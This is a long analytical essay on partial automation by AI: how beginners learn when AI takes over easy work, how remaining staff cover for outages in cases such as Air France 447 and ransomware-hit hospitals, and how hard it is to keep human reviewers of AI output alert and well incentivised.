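The best field evidence that novices retain what they learn from AI comes from a study of 5,172 customer support agents. With an AI assistant suggesting replies during live conversations, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and new and less skilled agents gained the most. Tsipursky reports that agents who had used the assistant kept some of their gains during outages. The less experienced ones had also begun to write more like the strongest agents. This evidence is only suggestive because the outages were not a planned experiment.

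Tsipursky attributes the difference to feedback. An agent who edits a suggested reply sees how the customer reacts and can do better next time, but a student who copies a solution skips the exercise. Another likely reason is that agents still handled every conversation themselves, even with the assistant.

That second reason matters most for partial adoption. Beginners still work on every case when an AI only suggests wording, but they lose the easy claims when it settles those without a person. None of these studies covers beginners who never see those cases, so even the encouraging results are weak evidence about such beginners.

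### Who pays for training?

Even when beginners could learn the work, somebody has to pay for their training. The economist Gary Becker argued that firms won't pay for skills that are useful elsewhere, because a rival can hire the workers once they know the job. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* describes how firms usually get around this by having juniors do simple work that earns money while they learn. A law firm, for example, can bill $400–600 an hour for a first-year lawyer to review contracts.

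Suppose a junior costs a firm $150,000 in pay and $50,000 in senior colleagues' time, and brings in $220,000. The firm gains $20,000 a year. If AI then does half of the junior's work and clients stop paying for that half, the firm loses $90,000 a year. It could try to recover the money by underpaying the worker later, but a rival that spent nothing on training could offer full pay.

In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) work out when this bargain survives. They compare the output of a fully trained worker with that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e, about 2.72, careers are at least as profitable as they were before AI. If it is below e, seniors have less knowledge to sell, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could make the career collapse.

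A simplified version of the bargain shows where e comes from. A junior works unpaid for T years while a senior passes on knowledge bit by bit. A fully trained worker produces 1 unit a year, and x(t) is what the junior can produce after t years. The junior could leave at any time and earn x(t), so the senior has to hold back enough knowledge to make staying worthwhile. If both discount future income at a rate r, the most the senior can safely have taught by year t is

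x(t) = e^(−r(T − t))

The senior keeps the junior's output during training. Its total value at the start is

V = T e^(−rT)

The senior's gain from each trainee, V, is greatest when the period of unpaid work, T, equals 1/r. The junior's starting level, x(0), is then 1/e, so the senior first teaches the junior enough to produce about 37% of an expert's output, then teaches the rest slowly in exchange for work. An AI that produces less than 37% doesn't change this arrangement. If AI produces 80%, the junior has to start at 80% to be useful, and the senior has only the last fifth left to teach. With r at 10% a year, the period of unpaid work shrinks from ten years to just over two, and the senior's gain from each trainee falls by half. Juniors would welcome a shorter apprenticeship, but fewer seniors would offer one. AI that also makes experts more productive would raise the ratio of an expert's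 output to the AI's and help preserve the bargain.

Automation can make training worse even if no beginner loses a job. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025, revised June 2026) presents a model in which beginners become as good as the expert they work for, and only the best experts take on beginners. If each of those experts needs five beginners, the top 20% of experts train the whole next generation. If automation cuts the number to two, the top 50% have to train them, and the average mentor drops from the 90th percentile of skill to the 75th. Each generation then learns from slightly worse mentors than it would have otherwise.

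The result reverses if AI saves top experts so much time that they can supervise more beginners than before. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the pessimistic version better, but acknowledges there is little direct evidence on who beginners now work for. Beginners can't easily borrow to pay for a better mentor, because lenders can't repossess a skill if the borrower defaults. A training levy on every employer in an industry would address Becker's problem more directly, because firms that poached workers would also have paid for training.

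### Are firms hiring fewer beginners?

The evidence on young workers is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (*No Widespread Displacement…*, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Kellogg Insight (2026) cites research that found hiring in exposed occupations fell for entry-level workers but not experienced ones.

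Studies in France and Canada find less of an effect. In *Generative AI* (October 2026), the Banque de France reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but that total headcount has not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics (November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that a weak labour market explains at least part of the drop.

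None of these figures measures training, so never-skilling could be well under way before it affected employment figures, or absent despite a fall in hiring. A profession could hire as many beginners as ever and fail to train any of them if they spent their first years approving AI output. It could also hire a fifth fewer and still replace most of its experts, as long as the beginners did real work.

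### Drivers who qualify only on automatics

Learner drivers in Britain are a rare case where official records show who learns an older skill, in this case driving a manual car. Automatics accounted for 29.4% of driving tests in 2025/26, up from about 4% in 2007/08, according to *Automatic driving tests hit record high as EV transition reshapes learner market* (2026) by The AA, a British motoring organisation that runs driving schools.

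That share is still low considering what people buy. About 83% of new cars are automatic, according to The AA's *When will auto driving tests overtake manual tests*, yet around 70% of tests are in manuals. Licensing law is probably a major reason. The BBC's *End of the road for manual drivers?* explains that passing in a manual gives a driver a full licence, while passing in an automatic covers only automatics. Learners therefore have a reason to learn to drive a manual even if they expect to do so rarely.

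The number of people who learn to drive a manual has held up better than their share of all learners. Figures in The AA's *UK Driving Tests Shift Gears* imply that manual passes rose from about 643,000 in 2012/13 to 685,000 in 2024/25, because the total number of passes grew. Automatics made up 23.5% of passes in 2024/25 but about 12% over all thirteen years. Most young drivers could therefore drive a manual when they passed their test, but many will then buy an automatic and get out of practice.

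The supply of teachers may change sooner. About a quarter of the AA's instructors teach in automatics, but 37% of its trainee instructors in 2025 chose to start in one. For now, a driver who knows only automatics could learn to drive a manual quickly. Carscoops' *Is 1 Hour Enough For Automatic Drivers To Learn Stick Shift?* (2026) reports that the AA thinks an hour may be enough. In an emergency, getting the licence would take much longer than learning, because the driver has to pass another test, and the average wait for one was 22.4 weeks in May 2026.

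### When the cases run out: breech birth

Vaginal breech birth is much harder to learn, and its recent history shows what can happen when beginners have too few cases. Caesareans rather than machines replaced it, but the effect on training is similar. About 4% of babies are in the breech position at the end of pregnancy, with their buttocks or feet towards the birth canal. In 2000, the Term Breech Trial reported fewer deaths and less illness among newborns when doctors planned a caesarean. Hospitals in many countries then largely gave up vaginal breech births, which now account for less than 5% of breech births at term in the UK and the US, according to *The OptiBreech Trial Feasibility Study* (Davies, Hodder and colleagues, 2025).

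Doctors who already knew how to deliver breech babies vaginally could keep that skill until they retired, but their successors had little chance to learn it. *Women’s experiences of planning a vaginal breech birth in Australia* reports that many clinicians were finishing their training with little or no experience of these births. *The Use of 360° VR Video, Educational Videos, and High‐Fidelity Physical Models* cites an Australian study in which only 48.1% of trainee obstetricians felt confident about them.

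Hospitals still need staff who can deliver breech babies vaginally, because some women choose a vaginal birth and others arrive in labour before anyone has noticed that the baby is breech. Davies and colleagues report that badly managed vaginal breech births, diagnosed late in labour, account for 12% of what the National Health Service (NHS) spends on obstetric litigation over cerebral palsy, although they make up 0.3% of births.

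Later research also found that children's long-term outcomes were similar whichever way they were born. *Women's experiences of breech birth decision making* notes that clinical guidelines now support vaginal breech birth, but many clinicians who would like to offer it lack the skill. A profession can therefore decide to return to a method it had replaced and find that too few of its members still know how to do it.

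Thirteen NHS hospitals have tried to rebuild skill in vaginal breech birth with dedicated teams. Staff counted as proficient if they had attended at least ten such births. The 21 staff whom Davies and colleagues interviewed had attended a median of six in their careers and two in the past year, and most staff outside these teams had presumably seen fewer. *The feasibility of team care for women*, a paper on the same project, reports that a fully proficient professional attended 27 of 40 vaginal breech births.

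A hospital with 5,000 births a year shows why progress is slow. It would have about 200 breech babies a year, of whom at most ten would be born vaginally. If 20 staff took turns attending those births, each would see one every two years and need twenty years to see ten.

A centre with plenty of cases can train people much faster. At a university hospital in Frankfurt, doctors attended ten vaginal breech births and then managed ten more under supervision. *Learning Breech Birth in an Upright Position Is Influenced by Preexisting Experience* (Jennewein, Brüggmann and colleagues, 2021) followed seven of these doctors through their next 20 births each. Six of the 140 babies had serious problems possibly related to the type of birth, and the rate did not differ significantly between doctors with and without earlier experience. Six cases are too few to rule out a modest difference, and all seven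 doctors were already specialists in high-risk pregnancies.

Some earlier experience even seemed to get in the way. Frankfurt teaches breech birth with the mother upright, but two doctors had previously learned a little about doing it with the mother lying on her back. They intervened by hand in 28 of 40 births, compared with 14 of 40 for the two doctors with no experience.

### Knowledge passed on by doing

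Books and videos help, but they can't replace the teacher in Frankfurt. Ide quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that an art nobody can specify in detail passes "only by example from master to apprentice". Such an art depends on tacit knowledge, which people can use but can't fully put into words. Ide also cites a study of a large American company, where young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code.

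In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi use the history of nuclear weapons and designers' recollections to argue that documents and equations are not enough to build a bomb. They concluded that if design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in an important but qualified sense be uninvented. A country that wanted them again would have to reinvent much of the work rather than copy it. It would probably do so faster than the first designers did, because it would know that a bomb could be built.

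How much this applies to AI-run work depends on the job. Claims handling has manuals and written decisions, so a new handler could learn much of the work from the files. But the files may not explain why an experienced handler thought a claim looked odd. AI trained on those decisions might preserve some of that judgement, but people would still have to learn it from the AI.

### How many cases does a trainee need?

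The earlier model of part-time practice, in which skill settles at gp / (gp + d), can also show when beginners stop learning the job. With p as the share of full-time practice, g as the speed of learning and d as the speed of forgetting, a trainee can reach a required standard S* only if

p > (d / g) × S* / (1 − S*)

With g = 4, d = 0.4 and a standard of 0.7, p has to be more than 0.23. A trainee with less practice than that never qualifies, however long the training lasts, because forgetting cancels out the learning. If full-time practice means 1,000 claims a year, the minimum is about 233 claims per trainee per year. The condition for the skill to survive is therefore

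H / k > 233

where H is the number of suitable claims that people still settle each year and k is the number of trainees who share them. The automated share of the work matters only through H, and an industry can also meet the condition by reducing k.

Suppose 100 insurance offices together receive 100,000 beginner-level claims a year. They can divide the claims that people still settle evenly among 100 trainees, one in each office. Or they can send those claims to a few training offices, where each trainee gets a full 1,000 a year and a new trainee starts whenever one qualifies.

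| Beginner-level claims settled by people | Time to qualify if spread thin | People qualifying per year if spread thin | People qualifying per year if concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 months | 300 | 300 |
| 50% | 9 months | 130 | 150 |
| 25% | Almost 3 years | 36 | 75 |
| 10% | Never | 0 | 30 |

Concentrating the claims in training offices makes little difference when people settle half of them, but when people settle only 10%, no one can qualify without it. A profession of 900 people with 30-year careers needs 30 recruits a year, so ten training offices would be just enough. The industry would have to set them up early, while it still had teachers. Newly qualified handlers would also need enough claims of their own to stay in practice. These numbers are invented, and a job whose skills fade faster would need far more cases.

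Concentration also means that trainees have to move and that a single closure could remove a large part of the supply. Women would have to travel to a specialist centre for breech births, and emergencies would still happen elsewhere. Jennewein and colleagues argue that every obstetrician should be able to handle an unexpected vaginal breech birth, even though not every hospital needs to offer planned ones.

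Unlike obstetrics trainees, office trainees can practise on cases that are already closed. An insurer could have beginners settle claims that AI has already settled and compare the results, which would raise H without slowing automation. But the insurer would pay for the same work twice, and a rival could still hire the handlers once they were skilled.

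## Can the remaining human workers take over when the machines fail?

The remaining workers can usually take over only part of the work. If a fifth of the people who once did a job still do it by hand, they can cover perhaps a third of the load when the machines stop. That may be enough for a few days, because plenty of work can wait. In past failures, people coped best when their equipment still worked and they had hours rather than seconds to respond.

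### How far a fifth of the workforce can stretch

Suppose 100 people used to settle an industry's insurance claims. AI now does 80% of the work, 20 people still do the rest by hand, and eight supervise the AI. If the AI fails everywhere at once, the 20 can work overtime and reach 130% of their normal output, which covers 26% of the load. The eight supervisors are out of practice and work at 60% of the normal pace, which adds 4.8% and brings the total to 30.8%. If half the load is essential, such as paying for emergency repairs, the workers fall 19.2 percentage points short of covering it.

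The example has one supervisor for every ten jobs the AI took over. With that ratio, and h people out of 100 still working by hand, the percentage of the load that people can cover is

C = 1.3h + 0.6 × (100 − h) / 10 = 6 + 1.24h

| People still working by hand, out of 100 | Load people can cover | Gap if 30% is essential | Gap if 50% is essential | Gap if 80% is essential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2% | 17.8 points | 37.8 points | 67.8 points |
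| 10 | 18.4% | 11.6 points | 31.6 points | 61.6 points |
| 20 | 30.8% | None | 19.2 points | 49.2 points |
| 35 | 49.4% | None | 0.6 points | 30.6 points |
| 50 | 68.0% | None | None | 12.0 points |

Finding work that can wait may help as much as employing more people. With 20 people working by hand, cutting the essential share of the work from 50% to 30% closes the gap. At 50%, the industry would need 36 people. But the essential share grows as an outage continues, because a claim that can wait two days often can't wait two months.

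A longer outage gives people time to retrain, but retraining helps slowly. After a few months, the 20 would probably have stopped working overtime and the supervisors would have regained their old pace, so together they would cover 28% of the load, slightly less than on the first day. Covering half would take 22 more people. If each of the 20 spent a quarter of the working day training one newcomer, coverage would drop to 23%, plus whatever the trainees produced. It would rise to 48% when the trainees qualified after four months, the time a full-time trainee needed in the earlier model. Rehiring people who used to do the job would be quicker, if enough were still available.

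The calculation also assumes that the 20 can get at the work. In side-by-side coexistence, they may work for a different insurer, which has its own customers to serve and no access to its rival's files.

### Power cuts and aluminium plants

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control software of three Ukrainian electricity distributors within half an hour and cut off about 225,000 customers. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the American power-industry security centre E-ISAC and the training institute SANS, describes how the attackers then tried to stop anyone from undoing the damage. They wiped computers, wrecked the devices that carried commands to the substations and, in one case, flooded a call centre with thousands of calls so that customers couldn't report outages.

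After the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid, staff restored power within hours by going to the substations and working the equipment by hand, according to *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)* from CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre linked to NATO. At one distributor, 30 substations were disconnected for three hours. The attackers had ruined the remote controls, but the switches still worked. Distributors usually keep line crews at local branches, so people who knew the equipment were presumably nearby. Even so, two months later the three distributors that were attacked were still running their networks with restrictions.

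Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company, had to take back a wider range of work after a ransomware attack on 19 March 2019. Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's files and demands payment to unlock them. Hydro reported that four of its five business areas still produced at close to the normal rate, using laborious manual procedures. The fifth, Extruded Solutions, had the worst disruption and the largest losses. Hydro put the total cost at about 800 million kroner, then roughly $90 million.

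The differences between plants are informative because the plants belonged to one company and none had warning. According to Hydro's notices from the day of the attack, cited by the technology news site BTW Media, the Norwegian smelters kept running with more manual work, while Extruded Solutions and Rolled Products had temporary stops because they had lost their connection to production systems. An article by Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, says the separation between Hydro's office computers and its factories helped sustain production, and recommends keeping something on paper for such emergencies. The comparison isn't perfect, since an extrusion plant probably depends more on customers' order data than a smelter does.

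Former Hydro employees who knew the older processes also came back to work, according to BTW Media's summary of an account by Microsoft, which assisted the recovery. That option depends on how long ago the company automated. Someone who retired five years earlier may remember the old procedures well, but after thirty years the company may not find anyone who does.

### Hospitals on paper

Ransomware has hit enough American hospitals for researchers to measure the harm. Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, linked the attacks to claims data from Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers older people. Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026) reproduces their main results. Hospitals provided 17–24% less care in the first week of an attack, and the amount of care recovered within three weeks. Among patients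 already in hospital when the attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34–38%.

An earlier draft, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay's *Hacked to Pieces?*, gives more detail on 74 attacks that affected 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. It implies that about 3.5% of comparable patients normally died in hospital, so the published increase would mean roughly one extra death for every 80 patients. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the draft's estimates were a 21% rise with one comparison group, which could plausibly be chance, and a 36% rise with another. The researchers found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge, so some of the patients who died in hospital might have died soon anyway. But the increase was larger in the most severe attacks, as expected if the attacks caused it.

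Staff at these hospitals lacked information and equipment. Revenue from outpatient scans and other imaging fell by 44% in the first week. During one attack in 2020, an employee reported having no access to patients' files or histories, and doctors couldn't see X-rays. The hospitals still had enough clinicians, as the number providing care hardly changed compared with other hospitals, and a week is too short for clinicians to forget how to treat patients.

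Attacked hospitals could send new patients elsewhere, and they received 26% fewer by ambulance. Neighbouring hospitals took in nearly all the displaced emergency patients, with no detectable rise in deaths among their own. This is the best evidence that a side-by-side reserve can work, although the reserve hospitals had working computers and were not running on paper. They were available because only about 4% of American hospitals suffered an attack in those six years. If every hospital in a city relied on the same AI supplier and it failed, the city would have no unaffected hospitals to take the patients.

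### Air France 447

The crew of Air France 447 had seconds to adjust, rather than the days hospitals had. On 1 June 2009, their Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet between Rio de Janeiro and Paris when ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and two copilots had to fly by hand while the captain was resting. The aircraft went from cruising to hitting the Atlantic within four and a half minutes, killing all 216 passengers and 12 crew (AeroSafety World, 2012).

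AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* summarises the official French inquiry. Neither copilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude or with unreliable airspeed readings. In less than a minute, their control movements took the aircraft outside the limits of safe flight. Although a warning sounded for 54 seconds, they didn't recognise that the aircraft had stalled, or lost much of the lift from its wings. Neither called for the written procedure for unreliable airspeed.

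In a passage quoted by FlightGlobal, the investigators attribute the excessive movements to "the startle effect and the emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection", which the lack of training made worse. With a few calm minutes, the same pilots might well have found the right page and followed it.

### When AI services fail

The clearest recent case of an AI service needing more human help than it could get occurred during a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A substation fire cut power to about 30% of the city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully, but that so many requested confirmation at once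 that a backlog built up. The delays added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, gives a less favorable account. More than 1,500 of the cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. The stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. The blackout also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), which could have made it harder for cars to contact the remote staff.

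Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote staff it has per car, but a hypothetical example shows how such a backlog arises. If 1,500 cars each send a request for help once every two hours, and each request takes one person a minute, 12 or 13 people can handle them. If a blackout makes every car send a request once every ten minutes, the company needs 150 people. A staff large enough for an ordinary day can be far too small when many machines hit the same problem at once. Waymo's main remedy was to give its cars more information about power cuts so they can decide what to do without remote help. That should shorten the queue in the next blackout, but it will also give the remote staff less practice.

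Failures of office AI have been less dramatic. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers in 2025 and 2026 and compared it with the activity of people who write automatic trading programs for Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of people releasing a new program fell to about 67% of normal. It was still low two days later and rebounded on the third day. Arbitrage programs already in use, which profit from price differences between markets, kept trading as usual.

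Many of these programmers seem to have waited for the AI to return rather than write the code themselves. Waiting is sensible when an outage lasts hours, so it doesn't show that they had lost the ability. By contrast, *Beyond Code* (2025) describes a study that found no significant overall change in the output of Italian users of the code-sharing site GitHub under Italy's earlier ban on ChatGPT. Programmers may have become more dependent since then, but the two groups are too different to be sure.

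*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten heavy users in South Korea, mostly students, who were asked to go without language models for four working days. They worked more slowly, accepted lower standards, and put off or abandoned some tasks. They often underestimated how long the work would take, which suggests that a firm shouldn't rely on its staff's estimates when planning for an outage. One student had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT and doubted that it would be possible. Others came to understand their own work better. Because the participants were chosen for their heavy dependence on AI and knew it would be back within days, a typical office might behave differently in a long outage.

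The obvious fallback, switching to another AI service, can fail too. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down at the same time on 3 September 2026, which Walker's *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026) called unusual. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) adds Google's Gemini to the list. The companies identified no common cause, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, so the timing may have been a coincidence. Even without a shared fault, one service's customers could overload the others if they all switched at once.

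### What decided the outcome

| Case | Recent practice | Equipment and procedures that survived | Staff | Time to respond | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | Probably some, among line crews | Switches at the substations | Enough to restore power | Hours | Power back within hours, restrictions for at least two months |
| Hydro's smelters, 2019 | Probably some, with help from former employees | Factory systems, some procedures on paper | Enough, with much extra work | Days | Output close to normal |
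| Hydro's extrusion plants, 2019 | Probably similar | Lost connection to production systems | Probably similar | Days | Temporary stops and the largest losses |
| US hospitals, 2016–21 | Daily practice in care, probably little on paper | Records and scans often unavailable | Unchanged | Minutes to days, depending on the patient | 17–24% less care in the first week, more deaths among existing patients |
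| Air France 447, 2009 | No training in flying by hand at high altitude | A flyable aircraft and a written procedure, but no reliable airspeed | Two pilots, with the captain resting | Seconds | 228 deaths |
| Waymo, 2025 | Remote staff confirm choices and don't drive | Most cars still worked, mobile networks disrupted | Too few for the surge | Minutes | Service suspended, emergency vehicles delayed |

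Surviving equipment and information probably mattered most when people had hours or days to take over. Hydro's smelters and extrusion plants differed mainly in which systems still worked, and hospitals provided less care with the same number of clinicians. The reserve calculation therefore also needs a limit for available equipment and information. If an insurer's staff could cover 30.8% of the claims but had files for only 10%, they would settle at most 10%, and hiring more people would not raise that limit.

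Recent practice matters more as the time to respond gets shorter. A handler who has forgotten a step can look it up, while a pilot has to act correctly at once. No one in these cases had any useful warning, so we can't tell from them how much an hour's notice would have helped. The number of staff clearly decided the outcome only for Waymo, where requests rose suddenly and each one needed a person.

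These few cases cannot settle which factors matter most, especially as they differed in several ways at once. They are also well known because they did a lot of damage or because the recovery was impressive, and people rarely write reports on take-backs that went smoothly. The largest gap in the evidence is that most of the people who took over still knew the work. None of these cases followed decades in which hardly anyone had learned it, as happened with vaginal breech birth. They may therefore make skill look less important than it would be after a long period of partial automation.

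### Is the remaining work the right practice?

Even people who work by hand every day may not be practising the skills they will need when the automation fails. Long-haul pilots fly some landings by hand, but the autopilot does nearly all the flying at cruising altitude, where the thin air calls for gentler control movements. The crew of Air France 447 had to fly by hand at that altitude, which they rarely did in their normal work. Waymo's remote staff have a similar problem, because confirming a car's choice doesn't train them to drive it out of a junction.

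The kind of work left to people also affects how many of them are kept on. In the earlier example, 80 of every 100 claims are easy, 20 are hard, and AI settles 75 of the easy ones. If a hard claim takes four times as long as an easy one, the 25 claims left to people make up 53% of the original work. The insurer would still need about 53 of its 100 handlers, and by the formula above, they and the supervisors could cover about 72% of the load in an emergency. The handlers might have forgotten some routine steps, but they should soon manage easy claims because they settle hard ones all day.

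If people instead kept 25 easy claims and AI did everything else, the adoption figure would still be 75%, but people would be doing only 16% of the work. They and the supervisors could cover about 25% of the load. None of the remaining handlers would have settled a hard claim recently, so many hard claims would have to wait, even urgent ones.

People who practice a skill as a hobby are less useful as backup workers than their skill suggests. An American who drives a manual sports car could probably drive a manual delivery van, but such drivers have other jobs, and no delivery firm can call them in. Hydro's former employees were more useful because they knew the company's processes.

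Machines also tend to fail in conditions that make the work harder for people. The blackout that disrupted Waymo's cars also jammed the streets, and the ice that disconnected the autopilot also left the pilots without the airspeed readings they needed. If an insurer's AI failed during a storm that doubled the number of claims, the 28 people in the first example would cover only 15.4% of the workload.

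For now, therefore, leaving the hard cases to people gives an insurer the largest and most skilled group of claims handlers to take over if the machines fail. But that group will shrink as handlers retire, because few easy claims are left for beginners to learn on.

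## Does skill at a task let a person oversee an AI that does it?

Skill at a task helps a person judge an AI's work, but it doesn't keep that person alert when the AI is nearly always right. An insurer's best claims handler could easily approve a bad decision after 300 good ones. The skill an overseer needs also depends on the work, because some results are much easier to check than to produce, while others are hard even for experts to judge.

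### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known account of how automation undermines its own overseers. It is about industrial control rooms where computers had taken over the controls and people stayed on in case something went wrong.

Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who ends up watching the system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that operators used to keep up by running the plant all day. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After years of only watching, an expert may control the plant like a beginner and may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy adjustment.

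People in this position get little practice, yet stepping in takes more skill than normal operation, because by then something is usually wrong with the process. They also lack an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but there is no time for that in an emergency. The crew of Air France 447 faced much the same situation in 2009. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely have to act.

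Bainbridge called monitoring a computer's decisions "an impossible task", and the objection applies even to operators who have lost no skill. A company installs a computer because the computer makes some decisions better than people do, often faster and with more information. The operator then can't check each decision as it happens, only whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decision, it may not be good enough to assess it.

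That goes too far for much office work. An insurer might use AI because it is cheaper than people, not because it is better, and most claims can wait while somebody checks them. Bainbridge's short paper also relies on other researchers' experiments and doesn't measure how often overseers fail. However, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that depend heavily on technology and found the same ironies in them, although the technology had become faster and more reliable.

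### Why experts stop noticing errors

Bainbridge cites experiments from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people can't effectively watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

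Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It leads people to overlook problems the machine didn't flag, or to follow its wrong instructions without comparing them with other information. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, professional pilots in classic flight-simulator studies made such mistakes about 55% of the time, even though the information they needed was in front of them. Researchers staged the automation failures, so the figure doesn't measure how often pilots err on ordinary flights. But the studies do show that skilled people can miss an error even when they have the information to catch it.

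A more accurate machine may make people more careless. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes an account of an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications by the applicants' mathematical ability. Recruiters with a high-quality AI put in less effort and made worse decisions than those with a poorer AI or none. If that result holds elsewhere, a firm could upgrade its AI and get worse decisions from the staff who use it. However, recruiters don't normally judge people by mathematical ability, so they may have had less reason to trust their own judgement.

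### Ten errors in 10,000 outputs

Even an attentive reviewer has trouble when errors are rare. Suppose an AI produces 10,000 outputs a day and 10 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly flags 2% of good outputs will raise 6 true alarms and about 200 false ones. Only one alarm in 34 is real, and four errors still get through. If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, a day's alarms take 34 hours.

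The table changes one number at a time.

| Situation | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6 | 200 | 3% |
| Reviewer catches every error | 10 | 200 | 5% |
| Reviewer wrongly flags only 0.2% of good outputs | 6 | 20 | 23% |
| AI makes 100 errors a day | 60 | 198 | 23% |
| AI makes one error a day | 0.6 | 200 | 0.3% |

Because there is so much more good work than bad, an overseer's alarms become far more useful when the overseer gets better at recognising good work than when they get better at spotting bad work. This is a reason to keep overseers in practice on ordinary cases, since a claims handler who settles only unusual claims may start to see something unusual in every claim.

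A firm that judges its reviewers by how often they are right would also reward those who approve everything without looking. They make the right call on 99.9% of outputs, while the reviewer in the example does so on only 98%, despite catching most of the errors.

Knowing where the errors are likely to be would help a reviewer a great deal. Suppose the AI attaches a confidence score to each output, and the 500 least certain outputs include 8 of the 10 errors. A reviewer who reads only those 500, a twentieth of the total, would catch about 5 errors and raise about 10 false alarms, so one alarm in three would be real. However, the AI may be confident when it is wrong, and the reviewer would never see the two errors outside the 500.

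### The cost of keeping reviewers alert

Careful checking takes effort, and a manager can't easily tell whether someone has read an output or just clicked "approve". Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that the pay needed to keep people attentive rises sharply as AI errors become rarer, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Firms may respond by putting off better AI, accepting occasional failures without review, or preferring a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

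The reason is that a reviewer's effort changes the result only when the AI is wrong. Let p be the share of AI outputs that are wrong. Suppose a careful check costs the reviewer effort worth 50 cents and catches 60% of errors, and the firm pays a bonus B for every output that turns out to be right. Checking raises the expected bonus by 0.6pB, so it is worth the reviewer's while only if

0.6pB ≥ $0.50

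The bonus has to be at least $83 when one output in 100 is wrong, and at least $833 when one in 1,000 is wrong. The firm would pay it on nearly every output, because nearly every output is right. At the lower error rate, a firm with 10,000 outputs a day would spend over $8 million a day to obtain $5,000 worth of effort.

Changing the payment formula doesn't fully solve the problem. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that any payment based only on whether the final outputs are right must grow without limit as the error rate p approaches zero. This includes payments based on random spot checks and bonuses for overall accuracy. If reviewers receive a fixed payment per correct output, the cost grows at least in proportion to 1/p. For more complicated schemes with reviewers who are indifferent to risk, the proof guarantees only that the cost grows at least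 with the logarithm of 1/p. When errors fall from one in 100 to one in 1,000, the minimum cost guaranteed by the proof rises tenfold for the fixed payment but only by half for the more complicated schemes, so a well-designed bonus might remain affordable for a long time as errors become rarer.

These results come from a model in which reviewers care only about money and effort. Many radiologists and claims handlers also take pride in their work or worry about the people affected, though professional pride may not last through months of approving outputs that are almost always right. And a firm that could observe effort directly could pay for it.

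The firm could instead pay $833 for each error caught, which would cost about $5,000 a day in the example. The proof does not cover this scheme because the payment depends on what the AI got wrong as well as on the final result. But if a check takes 30 seconds, the work needs about ten reviewers, and each would find an error less than once a day. Their pay would depend heavily on luck, and they would have a strong incentive to flag anything doubtful.

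Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors among the AI's outputs and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they catch. If the firm plants an error in one output in 100, a bonus of $83 is enough, however accurate the AI becomes. The reviewers catch 60 of the 100 planted errors, so the bonuses again cost $5,000, and the firm corrects the other 40 because it already knows the answers. Planted errors also show what share of errors reviewers catch, which is otherwise hard to learn because errors that everyone misses are never counted.

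Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, since operators would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers that the firm plants some of the errors might prevent this loss of trust, as long as they can't recognise the planted ones. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real mistakes that people have already corrected. These resemble the AI's natural errors, but a very reliable AI makes few mistakes, and a new version may fail in different ways.

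### Do AI agents wear down their overseers?

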